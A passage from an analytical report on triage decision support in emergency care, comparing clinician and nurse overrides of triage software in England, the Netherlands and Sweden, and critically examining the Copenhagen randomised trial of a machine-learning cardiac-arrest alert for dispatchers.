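Clinicians do not routinely review Category 1 calls before dispatch, but almost all Category 3 and 4 calls are eligible for review. A senior clinician called a navigator looks through the eligible calls and can pass one to a colleague, who rings the patient and decides what response is appropriate. The patient may have to wait for that conversation, and the ambulance may also be delayed.

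Category 2 is harder because it mixes strokes and heart attacks with much less urgent problems. A national advisory group has approved some Category 2 codes for review. After the software produces one of these codes, the control room may hold the ambulance for up to 5 minutes while a navigator decides whether a review makes sense. If it does, the service can hold the ambulance for another 10 minutes. When the time runs out, the call automatically returns to its original position in the dispatch queue. Under extreme pressure, the two limits can rise to 10 and 30 minutes.

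This resembles operator veto, but the clinician has minutes to talk to the patient, whereas Sweden's automatic assignment leaves less than two seconds. The safeguard is sensible, though how much it delays an ambulance depends on how busy the service is. On a quiet day, a 15-minute hold could use up most of the 18-minute standard. In July 2025, the average Category 2 response in England took 28 minutes and 40 seconds, according to the Association of Ambulance Chief Executives' *National Ambulance Data Summary July 2025* (2025), so many of these patients would have been waiting anyway.

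Services can also review calls without delaying the ambulance. HSJ, a magazine for health managers, reported that three of the trusts trying out Category 2 reviews, in London, the South West and the East Midlands, sent an ambulance as soon as one was free, even if a clinician hadn't finished the review. The West Midlands delayed some dispatches by up to 23 minutes. Wrongly choosing a call for review does less harm if the ambulance isn't delayed, but it may already be on its way by the time a clinician decides it isn't needed.

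*Ambulance Quality Indicators Systems Indicators for January 2026*, the official monthly statistics, counts clinical reviews and calls that ended on the telephone, but does not measure whether the clinicians' decisions were right. Services must separate patients who received advice from those they referred elsewhere, and may not count patients as helped by telephone if they got no ambulance because of emergency rationing.

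According to NHS Pathways, services report deaths, serious injuries and coroners' inquests connected with the software to a separate shared log, and the developers must find a fix or a workaround within 24 hours if the software may have been a root cause and the risk is urgent. The log is a reasonable way to find faults in the questions, but it can't provide an error rate for clinicians because it relies on somebody suspecting a problem and doesn't count the calls that went well.

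### What happened to the reviewed calls

Few results from the Category 2 trials have been published. ITV News' *Some patients calling 999 to be redirected to GP or treatment centre* (2023) reported that about 40% of Category 2 patients could get a call back, and that nearly half of the call-backs ended with advice or a referral to another service. NHS England told HSJ that the trials had cut ambulance journeys by 4% without any adverse incidents.

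These figures are hard to reconcile. If clinicians had called back 40% of the patients and nearly half of those had not needed an ambulance, Category 2 journeys should have fallen by almost a fifth. The 4% may refer to a larger total. Clinicians also probably reached only some of the eligible patients before an ambulance did, since officials expected a greater benefit if trusts could assign more clinicians to the task.

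A report of "no adverse incidents" is weaker evidence of safety than it sounds. Even if a service sent 1,000 patients elsewhere, followed up every one and found no serious harm, the true rate could still be around three in 1,000. Without follow-up, a patient who went to another hospital or died at home might never be recorded as an incident. In June 2025, the health minister Karin Smyth told Parliament in the written answer *Ambulance Services* (2025) that the government had not assessed the merits of extending the London and West Midlands trials nationally. The national rules already allowed such reviews by then.

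Reviewers of an earlier project at South East Coast found more mixed results. They counted 89 calls that received a higher priority, including nine raised to the most urgent category. They could not entirely exclude harm in one of the cases they examined in detail. They also said better clinical governance would have made the effects on patients easier to measure.

More calls are ending without an ambulance. AACE put the share of calls that services resolved by telephone at 17% in July 2025, up from 10% in 2020. In the East of England, clinicians redirected 121,305 emergency calls in 2025, according to a parliamentary answer by Smyth (2026). She called these redirections successful, but the figure only counts how many took place.

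Much better data exist for patients whom NHS 111 refers to a clinician without sending an ambulance. In *Clinician-led secondary triage in England's urgent care delivery*, Sexton, Atherton and colleagues (2023) compared the urgency of 98,946 calls from 2019 and 2020 before and after a nurse's review. Nurses lowered the urgency in 74% of calls, raised it in 12% and left it unchanged in 15%. They lowered it in 92% of the calls for which NHS Pathways had recommended care within an hour, and 17% of those callers ended up with self-care or no urgency.

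But the nurses also classified 2% of all the calls as emergencies. That was almost 2,000 people who had not been sent an ambulance or directed to an emergency department after the first assessment. Calls about chest pain and breathlessness were the most likely to be upgraded. The software therefore appeared to overestimate the urgency of most calls but underestimate it for a small group, and changing its threshold for all calls could not correct both errors.

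Sexton and colleagues had no information on what happened to the patients, so their study cannot show whether the nurses were correct. The nurses also used a different program, Odyssey, so some of the changes may come from replacing one set of rules with another. Which nurse took the call was the strongest predictor of whether the urgency changed. The odds of lowering it differed almost fivefold between the two ends of the range that covered 95% of nurses. The middle half differed less, lowering between 69% and 79% of their calls.

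Lewis and colleagues studied 972,221 calls to NHS 111 about children under 16 in Yorkshire and the Humber from 2014 to 2017, and followed patients to hospital. A clinician was involved in about a quarter of the calls. Of those calls, 2.4% led to an ambulance, compared with 5.3% when only a non-clinical adviser was involved, and 31% led to a recommendation of care at home, compared with 0.9%.

Among children advised to stay at home, those whose parents had spoken to a clinician were less likely to go to an emergency department within 48 hours than those whose parents had spoken only to a non-clinical adviser. Those who went were not clearly more likely to be admitted (odds ratio 1.2, 95% interval 0.8 to 1.8). This is the most reassuring English evidence on lowering urgency, since more children should have needed a hospital later if clinicians had been wrongly keeping sick children at home.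 However, the interval is also compatible with a worrying increase in admissions. The two groups also differed from the start, with complaints in the "urgent" group making up 5.1% of the calls that non-clinical advisers handled alone and 2.6% of the others, perhaps because the software had already sent an ambulance to some of the sickest children before anyone asked a clinician.

### Dutch nurses who correct their own software

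The Dutch system is simpler and much easier to study. People who need a general practitioner at night or at the weekend phone an out-of-hours service, where a nurse enters their answers into the Netherlands Triage Standard. This program covers 56 main complaints and recommends one of six urgency levels, from resuscitation to telephone advice. The nurse may overrule the recommendation, often after asking the supervising doctor. Most callers don't need an ambulance, but the level just below resuscitation means an ambulance within 15 minutes, and the next level down means a doctor within an hour.

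The software records its recommendation before the nurse changes it, so researchers can compare its recommendation and the nurse's final choice with the eventual diagnosis. They have done this for three complaints by listening to recorded calls and asking patients' own doctors what had been wrong. In the table, a serious condition counts as detected if the patient got a high enough urgency.

| Complaint | Callers | Sensitivity, software | Sensitivity, after correction | Specificity, software | Specificity, after correction |
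|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest discomfort | 2,023 | 0.73 | 0.86 | 0.43 | 0.34 |
| Suspected stroke | 1,269 | 0.72 | 0.86 | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| Shortness of breath | 1,833 | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.65 |

In the chest discomfort calls, which date from 2014 to 2016, nurses moved 11.0% of the patients from a low to a high urgency and about 2% from high to low. Of the 285 patients with a heart attack or another life-threatening condition, 76 had a low urgency before these changes and 41 did afterwards. The changes improved safety substantially, but they also led to roughly 143 additional urgent responses for patients who turned out not to need them, or about four for each serious case caught.

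These overrides did harm by the joint-accuracy formula, because the share of all callers with the right urgency fell from about 47% to about 42%. But hardly anyone would conclude that the nurses should have kept the software's recommendations, since delayed care for a heart attack is much worse than an unnecessary visit.

Erkelens, Rutten and colleagues (2020), in *Accuracy of telephone triage in patients suspected of transient ischaemic attack*, found that nurses' corrections changed sensitivity and specificity by almost the same amounts for possible strokes as for chest discomfort, but here overall accuracy also improved, from around 61% to 65%. The study accepted a somewhat slower response for a transient ischaemic attack, a brief blockage that often precedes a stroke, than for a major stroke. Half of these callers had one of the two, so there were fewer healthy people to upgrade by mistake.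 The rounded percentages imply that the corrections gave about 97 more seriously ill patients an adequate urgency and led to about 46 unneeded upgrades.

Erkelens and colleagues suggest that overruling made triage safer "without compromising efficiency", since the confidence intervals for specificity before and after overruling overlap. This is too generous, because a slight overlap between intervals for the same patients doesn't show that specificity stayed the same. Specificity fell from 0.48 to 0.40, almost as large a drop as the one for chest discomfort.

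Calls about shortness of breath suggest that nurses do not reliably make the software safer. Spek, Venekamp and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy of urgency allocation in patients with shortness of breath*, studied calls from September 2020 to August 2021, during the COVID-19 pandemic. Nurses and doctors changed the urgency for 553 callers and lowered it for 325 of them. Urgent responses for people without a life-threatening condition fell by about 63. Of the 305 seriously ill patients, 170 had a high urgency before these changes and 165 after, a difference that could easily be chance. The software had made many errors that needed correcting, such as giving a low urgency to 13 of the 14 patients with anaphylaxis, a severe allergic reaction.

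It is unclear why nurses caught so many missed heart attacks and strokes but not these cases. They may have learned how heart attacks and strokes typically present, whereas breathlessness has dozens of causes, one of which dominated during the pandemic. The thesis *Telephone triage of patients with chest discomfort* reports that how nurses work with the program depends on whether it supports their own decision, which is consistent with all three results but doesn't explain them.

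The software's result also depends partly on the nurse's judgement. Among the callers with chest discomfort, 74% got a high urgency when the nurse chose shortness of breath as the main complaint, compared with 57% when the nurse chose chest pain. Some of that gap must be because the patients with shortness of breath were sicker. But a nurse who wants a faster response may be able to get one by choosing a different complaint, and the record will not show this as an override.

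The records of overrides are incomplete. Nurses are supposed to enter a reason, but the program lets them finish without one. In about a fifth of the stroke calls, the final urgency was unclear, for instance because a nurse had promised the caller an ambulance while the screen still showed a visit within three hours. Three experienced doctors, who did not know the diagnosis, had to decide what the nurse had meant. An analysis based only on the computer records would have counted many of these calls as agreement with the program.

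One response to such results is to improve the program instead. *Acute chest pain in out-of-hours primary care*, a Dutch review, recommends this as the main way forward, on the grounds that too many errors remain even after experienced staff intervene. Improving the program is difficult, however. In *Marburg Heart Score and INTERCHEST score for telephone triage* (2026), an updated chest-pain protocol correctly gave a low urgency to 67% of patients without a major event, but it missed 22 of the 36 patients who had one. The sample is small, but if the result holds, nurses using the protocol would see fewer unnecessary urgent cases and have to catch far more undertriage than before.

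### Raising and lowering are different bets

When a clinician raises the urgency unnecessarily, most of the burden falls on other patients. An ambulance or doctor is busy for an hour, and each patient further down the queue waits a little longer, usually without harm. When a clinician mistakenly lowers the urgency, one patient bears the whole risk. In *Impact of COVID-19 pandemic on the accuracy of telephone triage*, Spek, Dobbe and colleagues (2024) write that undertriage can lead to irreversible harm or death, while overtriage can strain services, raise costs and delay care for people who need it urgently.

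Some of these errors are also easier to correct than others. A crew sent on an unneeded emergency response sees the mistake within minutes of arriving. If a clinician wrongly closes the call with advice, nobody examines the patient, and the mistake is corrected only if the patient or a relative rings again. That could be difficult for someone who lives alone and is becoming confused.

Whether the nurses' corrections were worthwhile depends on *k*, the number of unneeded urgent responses that would be as bad as one missed serious case. For chest discomfort, the corrections added 143 unneeded responses and caught 35 serious cases, so they were worthwhile if *k* is greater than about 4. For shortness of breath, they were worthwhile only if *k* is below about 13, if the loss of five serious cases is taken at face value. Someone who thinks a missed pulmonary embolism is as bad as 50 unneeded responses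 should therefore approve of the corrections for chest discomfort and object to those for shortness of breath.

There is no single right value for *k*. An unneeded response is more dangerous when every ambulance is busy, because the next patient may come to harm as a result. This is a good reason to let English clinicians lower priorities, and to let them do so more freely under extreme pressure. But the same pressure leaves them less time for each call, and if they lower a priority wrongly, the longer wait does more harm.

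### Which calls reach a nurse

*A registry-based observational study comparing emergency calls assessed by emergency medical dispatchers* (Torlén Wennlund, Kurland and colleagues, 2022) examined 25,025 calls to SOS Alarm in Sweden from the first half of 2015. Dispatchers, who had 14 weeks of training but needed no medical background, handled 23,723 of them alone. In the other 1,302, they asked a nurse for help, and the nurse then became responsible for the priority. The study compared these priorities with the ambulance crew's first assessment of the patient. This is a less direct test of clinical support than it first seems.

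| | Dispatcher alone | With a nurse |
|---|---|---|
| Priority matched the crew's | 50.7% | 41.5% |
| Overtriage | 26.4% | 26.4% |
| Undertriage | 22.9% | 32.0% |
| Sensitivity for the most urgent cases | 54.6% | 29.6% |
| Specificity for the most urgent cases | 67.3% | 84.8% |

The nurses look worse than dispatchers alone on matching the crew's priority, undertriage and sensitivity, but better on specificity. They gave top priority to only 20% of their calls, compared with 43% for dispatchers alone, and missed most of the patients whom crews considered urgent. Nurses may have been too willing to trust a calm voice or a harmless explanation, and the figures are bad enough that SOS Alarm should have wanted to find out whether they were.

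But the dispatchers decided which calls the nurses got. They had no criteria for when to ask, and there were only 37 nurses for 463 dispatchers across the country. A dispatcher may well ask a nurse about an elderly woman who is "not herself", but doesn't need a second opinion to send an ambulance to a man with crushing chest pain. Crews classed 45% of patients as urgent when the dispatcher had handled the call alone and 33% when a nurse had been consulted, and the urgent cases among the nurses' calls were probably harder to recognise. If nurses get the calls that dispatchers find difficult, they can improve the decision on every one and still score lower than dispatchers working alone.

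The study also included only calls that ended with an ambulance. It therefore excluded calls in which a nurse correctly persuaded the caller that a visit to the health centre was enough, but included every call to which she sent an ambulance too slowly. It excluded another 3,237 calls because the crew had entered "same assessment as the dispatcher", although the dispatcher's assessment was presumably correct in many of them.

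Adjusting statistically for age or type of complaint would not solve this, because the record often omits what made the dispatcher hesitate. The English trials had the opportunity to avoid the problem through random selection. A service that cannot review every eligible Category 2 call could randomly choose which ones a clinician reviews, then follow both groups, including patients who received no ambulance, for deaths, hospital admissions and repeat calls.

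## Cardiac arrest alerts in Copenhagen

Copenhagen's ambulance service ran a randomised trial of software for recognising cardiac arrests between September 2018 and December 2019. The software analysed emergency calls live, and chance determined whether the dispatcher saw its alerts. It detected more arrests than the dispatchers did, but showing them the alerts made no clear difference to how many they recognised. The researchers concluded that dispatchers had not complied with the alerts. That may be true of a few calls, but the trial supports this conclusion much less than later accounts suggest.

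### How the alert worked

When someone's heart stops, the caller can keep blood moving by pressing on the patient's chest (cardiopulmonary resuscitation, or CPR) until the ambulance arrives, but the dispatcher first has to recognise the cardiac arrest. *Kunstig intelligens, stemmegenkelse og perspektiver i sundhedsvæsenet* (2017), a presentation by the region's ambulance service, Den Præhospitale Virksomhed, estimated that about 250 of the region's 1,300 yearly arrests went unrecognised until the ambulance arrived. The service had begun working with Corti, a newly founded Danish company, in 2016.

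Corti's software turned the audio of a call into text. A second program, trained on calls from 2014, estimated from the text how likely a cardiac arrest was. It updated the estimate every second, using everything said so far, and a conspicuous alert appeared on the dispatcher's main screen once the probability passed a fixed threshold. *On Assessing Trustworthy AI in Healthcare* (Zicari, Brusseau and colleagues, 2021), an ethical assessment, includes an example from the tool's initiators. The probability rises when the caller confirms that the patient is unconscious, and if the caller then mentions blue lips, it rises again and the alert appears.

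The software used only words. Many patients in cardiac arrest gasp for a while, and callers often mistake this for breathing, so the sound of gasping would be a valuable clue. But in an earlier version, passing buses and scraping chairs sounded similar enough to cause many false alerts, so the developers left background noise out.

The program therefore worked from the same conversation as the dispatcher, including the dispatcher's questions. Zicari and colleagues point out that a dispatcher who already suspects an arrest may steer the call in a way that triggers an alert. The alert then partly reflects the dispatcher's suspicion, which makes it less useful as a second opinion than the program's accuracy figures would suggest.

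Dispatchers could ignore an alert. If they heeded it, their instructions were to send an ambulance and a physician-staffed vehicle immediately. Zicari and colleagues describe an intermediate step in which the dispatcher asked again whether the patient was conscious and breathing. According to *To explain or not to explain?* (Amann, Vetter and colleagues, 2022), the dispatcher could dismiss the alert only after asking these questions.

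### The trial and its results

*Machine learning as a supportive tool to recognize cardiac arrest* (Blomberg, Folke and colleagues, 2019) reports the first test, which used recordings of 108,607 calls from 2014, 918 of which concerned a cardiac arrest. The program detected 84.1% of the arrests, while dispatchers had recognised 72.5%. The median time to recognition was 44 seconds for the program and 54 seconds for the dispatchers.

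*Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues, 2021) reports the randomised trial, which tested whether the program helped dispatchers recognise cardiac arrests. The service received 226,130 calls during the trial, but the program processed only 169,049 of them because its servers lacked capacity. It flagged a suspected arrest in 5,847 calls, of which 5,242 were eligible for the trial. The researchers randomly assigned about half of the eligible calls to show the dispatcher the alert. In the rest, the software recorded the alert but hid it.

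After randomisation the researchers excluded 4,588 calls. In 4,283 of them the alert was false, meaning that the national cardiac arrest registry had no matching case. Most of the others involved arrests but were repeat calls or otherwise unusual, such as requests from the police or calls in which somebody had already started CPR. That left 654 confirmed arrests.

| | Alert shown | Alert hidden |
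|---|---|---|
| Confirmed arrests | 318 | 336 |
| Recognised by the dispatcher | 296 (93.1%) | 304 (90.5%) |
| Average time to the alert | 83 seconds | 80 seconds |
| Average time to recognition | 103 seconds | 102 seconds |
| Dispatcher began CPR instructions | 206 (64.8%) | 208 (61.9%) |
| Average time to CPR instructions | 151 seconds | 149 seconds |

None of the differences between the groups was statistically significant. Blomberg and colleagues report a P value of .15 for recognition, the main outcome. A standard test on the counts in the table gives about .23, which is also not significant.

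The table also shows that dispatchers recognised more than nine in ten of these arrests but began CPR instructions in fewer than two-thirds, a problem that an alert could do little about. Some callers probably needed no coaching, because about a quarter of callers worked in health care, and a few could not reach the patient. Even so, the gap between recognition and instructions affected far more patients than the gap the alert was meant to close.

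Across all 169,049 calls, the program again detected more arrests than the dispatchers, identifying 85.0% of the 1,110 that ambulance crews had not witnessed, compared with the dispatchers' 77.5%. However, only 17.8% of the calls it flagged were actual arrests, compared with 55.8% of those the dispatchers suspected. These results closely match those from the 2014 recordings, so the program evidently worked about as well on live calls as its developers had expected.

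Blomberg and colleagues did not test whether the alerts improved survival, although the 2017 presentation had listed survival among the research questions. The researchers told Zicari and colleagues that testing this would have required several centres or about eight years. Eight years looks optimistic. If the alerts had led dispatchers to recognise every arrest they would otherwise have missed, and recognition had raised those patients' chance of survival by 10 percentage points, survival in the whole group would have risen by only about one point, say from 10% to 11%. A trial would need nearly 15,000 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that increase, which would take roughly 60 years at Copenhagen's pace.

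### The price of following every alert

Blomberg and colleagues also calculated what would have happened if dispatchers had acted on every alert. In the group that saw the alerts, they would have recognised the remaining 22 of the 318 arrests, and they would have recognised arrests about 20 seconds sooner on average. They would also have sent 1,519 additional full responses, each with an ambulance and a physician-staffed vehicle, which would have raised the number of ambulances sent with lights and sirens by 2.7%, from 56,449 to 57,968.

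The 1,519 responses come from false alerts in both groups, so they should be divided by the additional arrests in both groups, not by the 22 alone. If dispatchers had also seen and followed the hidden alerts, they would have recognised another 32 arrests, for a total of 54. That is about 28 unneeded full responses for each additional arrest. By comparison, Dutch nurses who corrected their software's advice on chest discomfort caused about four unneeded urgent responses for each serious case they caught.

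Twenty-eight may still be acceptable. Zicari and colleagues cite a common estimate that the chance of survival falls by about 10% with each minute without resuscitation, and that almost nobody survives after 15 minutes. By the same estimate, recognising the other arrests 20 seconds earlier would also help, though only slightly for any one patient. But there would have been about three extra responses a day, or four if the servers had handled every call. The 2.7% refers to ambulances. Physician-staffed vehicles are presumably scarcer, so the burden on them would have been proportionally greater.

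The calculation assumes that dispatchers would have acted on the alert immediately, which their protocol did not require. Repeating the questions about consciousness and breathing would use up part of the 20 seconds. It would also reveal many false alerts before a vehicle left, for example when the caller says the patient is talking. Using the alerts as intended should therefore lead to fewer than 28 responses per arrest, but also save less time.

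Dispatchers missed roughly 250 of the 1,110 arrests. Following every alert would have caught only 54 of these, about a fifth. In the rest, either the program had raised no alert or the call fell under one of the trial's exclusions.

### Did dispatchers ignore the alerts?

Blomberg and colleagues wrote that "it appears that dispatchers did not comply with alerts". Amann and colleagues, two of whom had worked on the trial, made the stronger claim that dispatchers "rarely adequately acted on the system's alert". These statements seem inconsistent with the finding that dispatchers recognised 93.1% of the cardiac arrests for which an alert was shown.

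Most of that agreement would have occurred without the alert, because dispatchers recognised 90.5% of the arrests when it was hidden. With this baseline agreement, recognition could have risen by at most 9.5 percentage points, even if every alert had been right and dispatchers had always followed them. The researchers had planned the trial to detect a difference of 10 percentage points.

They had taken the 10 points from the earlier study, which measured the program's lead over dispatchers across all arrests. But the trial could include only arrests that the program had flagged, and dispatchers were unusually good at recognising those. This may be because a call that is clear enough for the program is usually clear enough for a person, or because the dispatcher's questions had helped to trigger the alert. Zicari and colleagues report that dispatchers and the program tended to miss the same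 patients, though the program missed fewer.

The trial could easily have missed a smaller benefit. For an 80% chance of a significant result, the alerts would have had to raise recognition by about 5.5 percentage points, preventing well over half of the missed arrests. The observed difference was 2.6 points, with a 95% interval of about −1.6 to 6.8. Dispatchers in the group with alerts missed 22 of 318 arrests, compared with the 30 they would have missed at the rate of the group without alerts. The alerts may have prevented those eight misses, as many as 20, or none. By chance, the group with alerts also included more callers who had no access to the patient (17 compared with eight), which could have hidden a small benefit.

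In the Swedish trial of a program that ranks waiting patients, by contrast, the gap between compliance and baseline agreement was about 27 points. Swedish dispatchers were choosing between patients, where reasonable people often disagree, so a recommendation could change many more decisions. The larger gap therefore doesn't mean they were more obedient.

The timing gives somewhat better support to the idea that alerts changed little. On average, dispatchers recognised an arrest 20 seconds after an alert appeared, and 22 seconds after a hidden alert would have appeared. If dispatchers had reacted strongly to the alerts, the difference should have been more than two seconds. Still, asking two questions and waiting for a distressed caller to answer takes time, so a dispatcher who followed the protocol exactly might not have been much faster than one who had already begun to suspect an arrest.

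In some of the 22 missed arrests, the dispatcher may have been right to dismiss the alert. Zicari and colleagues mention patients who were alive at the start of a call and collapsed during it, and others whose hearts stopped between the alert and the ambulance's arrival. A dispatcher who asked the two questions and heard that such a patient was awake would have been right to dismiss the alert, even though the registry later confirmed an arrest.

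The biggest gap in the evidence concerns the false alerts, which made up more than four-fifths of the randomised calls. Excluding them from the main outcome was reasonable, because dispatchers can't recognise an arrest that didn't happen. Dispatchers saw 2,122 false alerts, and another 2,161 were hidden from them. Comparing the responses in these two groups would have shown whether the alerts led dispatchers to send physician-staffed vehicles, or to start chest compressions, for patients who didn't need them. The researchers also recorded whether dispatchers heeded or ignored each alert, but didn't report either rate in their article.

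The trial therefore measures under-reliance but not automation bias. In terms of the joint-accuracy formula, it shows that dispatchers failed to act on about 7% of correct alerts, but not how many incorrect alerts they recognized as wrong. A dispatcher who rejected most alerts would usually have been right. Dispatchers who "rarely acted on the alert" may have complied poorly, or these nurses and paramedics may have noticed that most alerts were wrong.

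### Mistrust and false alarms

Zicari and colleagues tried to find out why the alerts had so little effect. Their group, which included philosophers, lawyers, doctors and computer scientists, applied the European Commission's ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI to the Copenhagen tool. They excluded Corti to avoid a conflict of interest, but two of the trial's authors took part and co-wrote the article. The group described its work as both a joint self-assessment and an independent assessment, but the first description is more accurate.

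The assessment group's main suggestion was that dispatchers did not trust the alert. Perhaps managers had presented it as a way of catching dispatchers' failures, or there were too many false alarms, or the display was too easy to overlook. Some members wondered whether dispatchers, who had helped to design the display in workshops, preferred one that put little pressure on them. Zicari and colleagues presented these ideas as hypotheses still to be verified. Amann and colleagues report that the assessment workshops brought together the tool's initiators and members of the assessment group, so the suggestion that dispatchers mistrusted the tool doesn't seem to have come from the dispatchers.

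False alarms are the most plausible of these reasons. The 2,581 alerts that appeared during the 16-month trial amount to about 40 for each of the centre's 65 or so dispatchers, and on average only about seven of those 40 concerned a real arrest. That is enough for a dispatcher to learn that the alert is usually wrong. The assessment mentions "alert fatigue", the tendency to stop responding to warnings that come too often, but one alert every 12 days is unlikely to exhaust a dispatcher.

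Dispatchers also had few opportunities to learn when the alert was right. Zicari and colleagues found no structured way for ambulance crews to tell them what had happened to a patient. A dispatcher who dismissed a correct alert might never find out, while a false alert often became obvious during the call, when the patient started talking. As a result, dispatchers could easily come to trust the tool less than its accuracy warranted.

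Training was brief. The lead researcher presented the tool and its protocol in one-hour sessions at four staff meetings, then spent a month at the centre while every alert was visible, so that most dispatchers would see one before the trial began. Blomberg and colleagues later wrote that they should have provided more education. More training might help, but it isn't obvious what it should teach. Dispatchers shouldn't be told to trust an alert that is wrong four times in five, but teaching them to repeat the two questions every time, however sure they feel, would take very little time or money.

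In their assessment, Zicari and colleagues raise the more radical possibility of forbidding dispatchers from ignoring alerts. They argue that a patient in cardiac arrest suffers the same harm whether the dispatcher dismissed a correct alert or abandoned a correct suspicion because no alert had appeared. Since the program detects more arrests than dispatchers do, they expect more patients to die overall if dispatchers are free to ignore it. They weigh this against the value of human control and the fact that dispatchers remain responsible for the decision.

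This argument covers only the patients in cardiac arrest. If dispatchers had to obey every alert, other patients would also have to wait when a physician-staffed vehicle left for a false alarm. CPR on someone who doesn't need it is a smaller worry, because a conscious patient will usually resist, though prolonged compressions can break ribs. Requiring dispatchers to ask the questions again and then decide for themselves seems much better than requiring them to obey, and it was already part of the protocol.

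Zicari and colleagues also worried that dispatchers would defer to alerts too often. They doubted that many people would dare to decide against the machine, because a dispatcher who ignores a correct alert has to justify it afterwards. Both concerns could be right, since a dispatcher may readily dismiss alerts in ordinary calls but defer to them when a mistake could lead to an inquiry.

A different risk is that dispatchers may start to take the absence of an alert as reassurance once every alert is visible. During the trial, they could infer very little from a missing alert, because the software hid half of its eligible alerts and the servers missed a quarter of all calls. The program missed 15% of arrests, more often when the caller was not beside the patient, spoke with a heavy dialect or did not speak Danish. Juul Grabmayr, Dicker and colleagues (2024), in *Optimising telecommunicator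 recognition of out-of-hospital cardiac arrest*, cite a follow-up analysis of the missed arrests. In 31% the caller had presented the problem as some other condition, in 28% the caller had described normal breathing, and in 23% there was a language barrier. Dispatchers who speak English or German may manage some of the calls with a language barrier better than the program, provided they don't wait for an alert.

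### Whether an alert should come with reasons

The Copenhagen alert did not show dispatchers which words had triggered it or how far the program's confidence was above the alert threshold. An early mock-up in the 2017 presentation did include a probability. In the mock-up, a relative describes breathing that sounds like snoring, and two seconds later the screen shows a probability of cardiac arrest of over 90% and suggests starting chest compressions.

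Such a number would help only if it were accurate. Fewer than one in five of the trial's alerts were correct, so a message showing 90% each time would have misled dispatchers. A well-calibrated display might have shown 10% for some alerts and 60% for others, giving dispatchers a reason to treat them differently. The Swedish ranking program makes a cruder distinction with its red and orange markers.

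Amann and colleagues set out the arguments about explanations by imagining two futures for the tool. In the first, it stays as it is, and its developers rely on proving that it works. On this view, clinicians care whether a source is reliable, and few of them demand a full account of how it reaches its results. But the proof has to come from a trial, where people must use the tool before it has been shown to work. If they don't trust it, they won't follow it, and the trial will fail even if the tool is good. Amann and colleagues believe this happened in Copenhagen, though the small room for improvement explains the result at least as well.

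In the second future, the screen highlights the words that contributed most to the alert. A dispatcher might notice that a remark she dismissed early in the call has become important, or that the program has reacted to a meaningless phrase. She could then use the program's higher sensitivity and still filter out many of its false alarms. One general method for producing such highlights, LIME, approximates a complicated model with a simpler one around a single case. It can be used without access to the model's inner workings, which matters because Corti's software is proprietary.

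There are serious objections to this. The highlights come from the approximation, so they may misrepresent what the original program did. People may mistake a statistical association for a medical cause. Amann and colleagues also cite experiments in which explanations did not make users more likely to follow a program's predictions. In others, users found it harder to spot a transparent model's errors, possibly because they had too much information to process. A dispatcher listening to a panicking caller has even less attention to spare. A developer could also produce convincing explanations that leave out anything embarrassing.

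Amann and colleagues cautiously favour explaining the alerts. They see no valid argument against including explanations if these are sound and dispatchers can understand them quickly, but they oppose legally requiring them in every system. Without explanations, they argue, the tool hardly deserves to be called decision support. They argue that a dispatcher who disagrees with an unexplained alert can only comply or refuse, and that patients might be better off if dispatchers left the decision entirely to the software.

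Besides following or overriding an alert, a dispatcher can ask the caller another question, and the answer is better evidence about the patient than any explanation of the program's reasoning. An explanation would be most useful if it pointed to the right question. For example, "Possible arrest: caller said 'snoring'" would prompt a dispatcher to check the patient's breathing again. Nobody has tested whether such a message would work better than the plain alert used in Copenhagen, and a trial would have to measure how dispatchers handled false alerts as well as real ones.

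### What happened after the trial

Zicari and colleagues say that the service put the tool into production in autumn 2020, after the trial had ended but before its results were published. They were told that the tool had no CE certification as a medical device, and they thought it very likely that it should legally be classed as one.

Region Hovedstaden's 2021 catalogue of its AI projects, *Kunstig intelligens kommer patienterne til gavn*, describes the tool as permanent decision support, under a heading that translates as "Artificial intelligence saves more lives". In the entry, Freddy Lippert, the ambulance service's director and a co-author of the trial, says the tool makes it possible to recognise 10% more arrests. That figure refers to what the program can detect, and the trial had found no such gain when dispatchers used it. A modest benefit remained possible, so keeping the tool was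 defensible, but the evidence did not justify the heading. In February 2022, Amann and colleagues still described the tool as in use. Its status since then is less clear.

Corti had looked beyond Copenhagen from early on. The World Economic Forum's *This AI detects cardiac arrests during emergency calls* (2018), published three months before the trial began, credited the tool with preventing deaths and announced trials in four other European cities. *Assuring safe artificial intelligence in critical ambulance service response* (Sujan, Thimbleby and colleagues, 2022) described a plan to interview people in the Welsh ambulance service about the safety of such a tool and to draw up a formal safety case for it. Two of the paper's authors worked for Corti. The company also helped a doctoral researcher in Denmark's Region Zealand train a program that recognises strokes, according to the 2024 research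 report of the region's Præhospitalt Center. The Next Web reports that Corti has worked with Seattle's fire department since 2021.

Swedish researchers built a similar program and tested it on recordings from 2018, including 851 confirmed arrests. According to Juul Grabmayr and colleagues, the program recognised 36% of the arrests within a minute, compared with 25% for dispatchers, but over the whole call the two did equally well. The program found 6% of the arrests that dispatchers had missed, and dispatchers found 4% that the program had missed. The main potential benefit of an alert here is speed, though using both would also detect slightly more arrests than either alone.

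Other groups have used the kinds of sounds that were discarded in Copenhagen. One group trained a smartphone and a smart speaker to detect gasping, using 162 emergency calls, and tested the system on 164 hours of recordings of people asleep. It wrongly flagged only 0.22% of the audio segments, but that was 515 segments, or about three an hour.

Juul Grabmayr and colleagues found 62 studies on recognising cardiac arrests in a search up to June 2024, of which only the Copenhagen trial was randomised. Later reviews still rely on older evidence of what programs can detect. *Artificial Intelligence in Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation*, from November 2025, cites the 2014 recordings to support the "clear potential" of machine learning for dispatchers. A systematic review with almost the same title, *Artificial intelligence in cardiopulmonary resuscitation*, from July 2026, describes predicting arrests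 from heart tracings and detecting worsening patients as the most promising uses. Neither kind of evidence can show how a dispatcher will respond to an alert during a call.

Simpler measures may achieve as much. In another Danish study that Juul Grabmayr and colleagues include, managers trained dispatchers to follow their existing protocol strictly on every call and added pop-up reminders. Recognition of cardiac arrest rose from 82% to 93%. The study compared results before and after the change without a control group, so something else may have contributed. But the rise of 11 percentage points is more than the Copenhagen alerts could have produced in their trial, even if dispatchers had followed every one.

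## Ranking waiting patients in two Swedish regions

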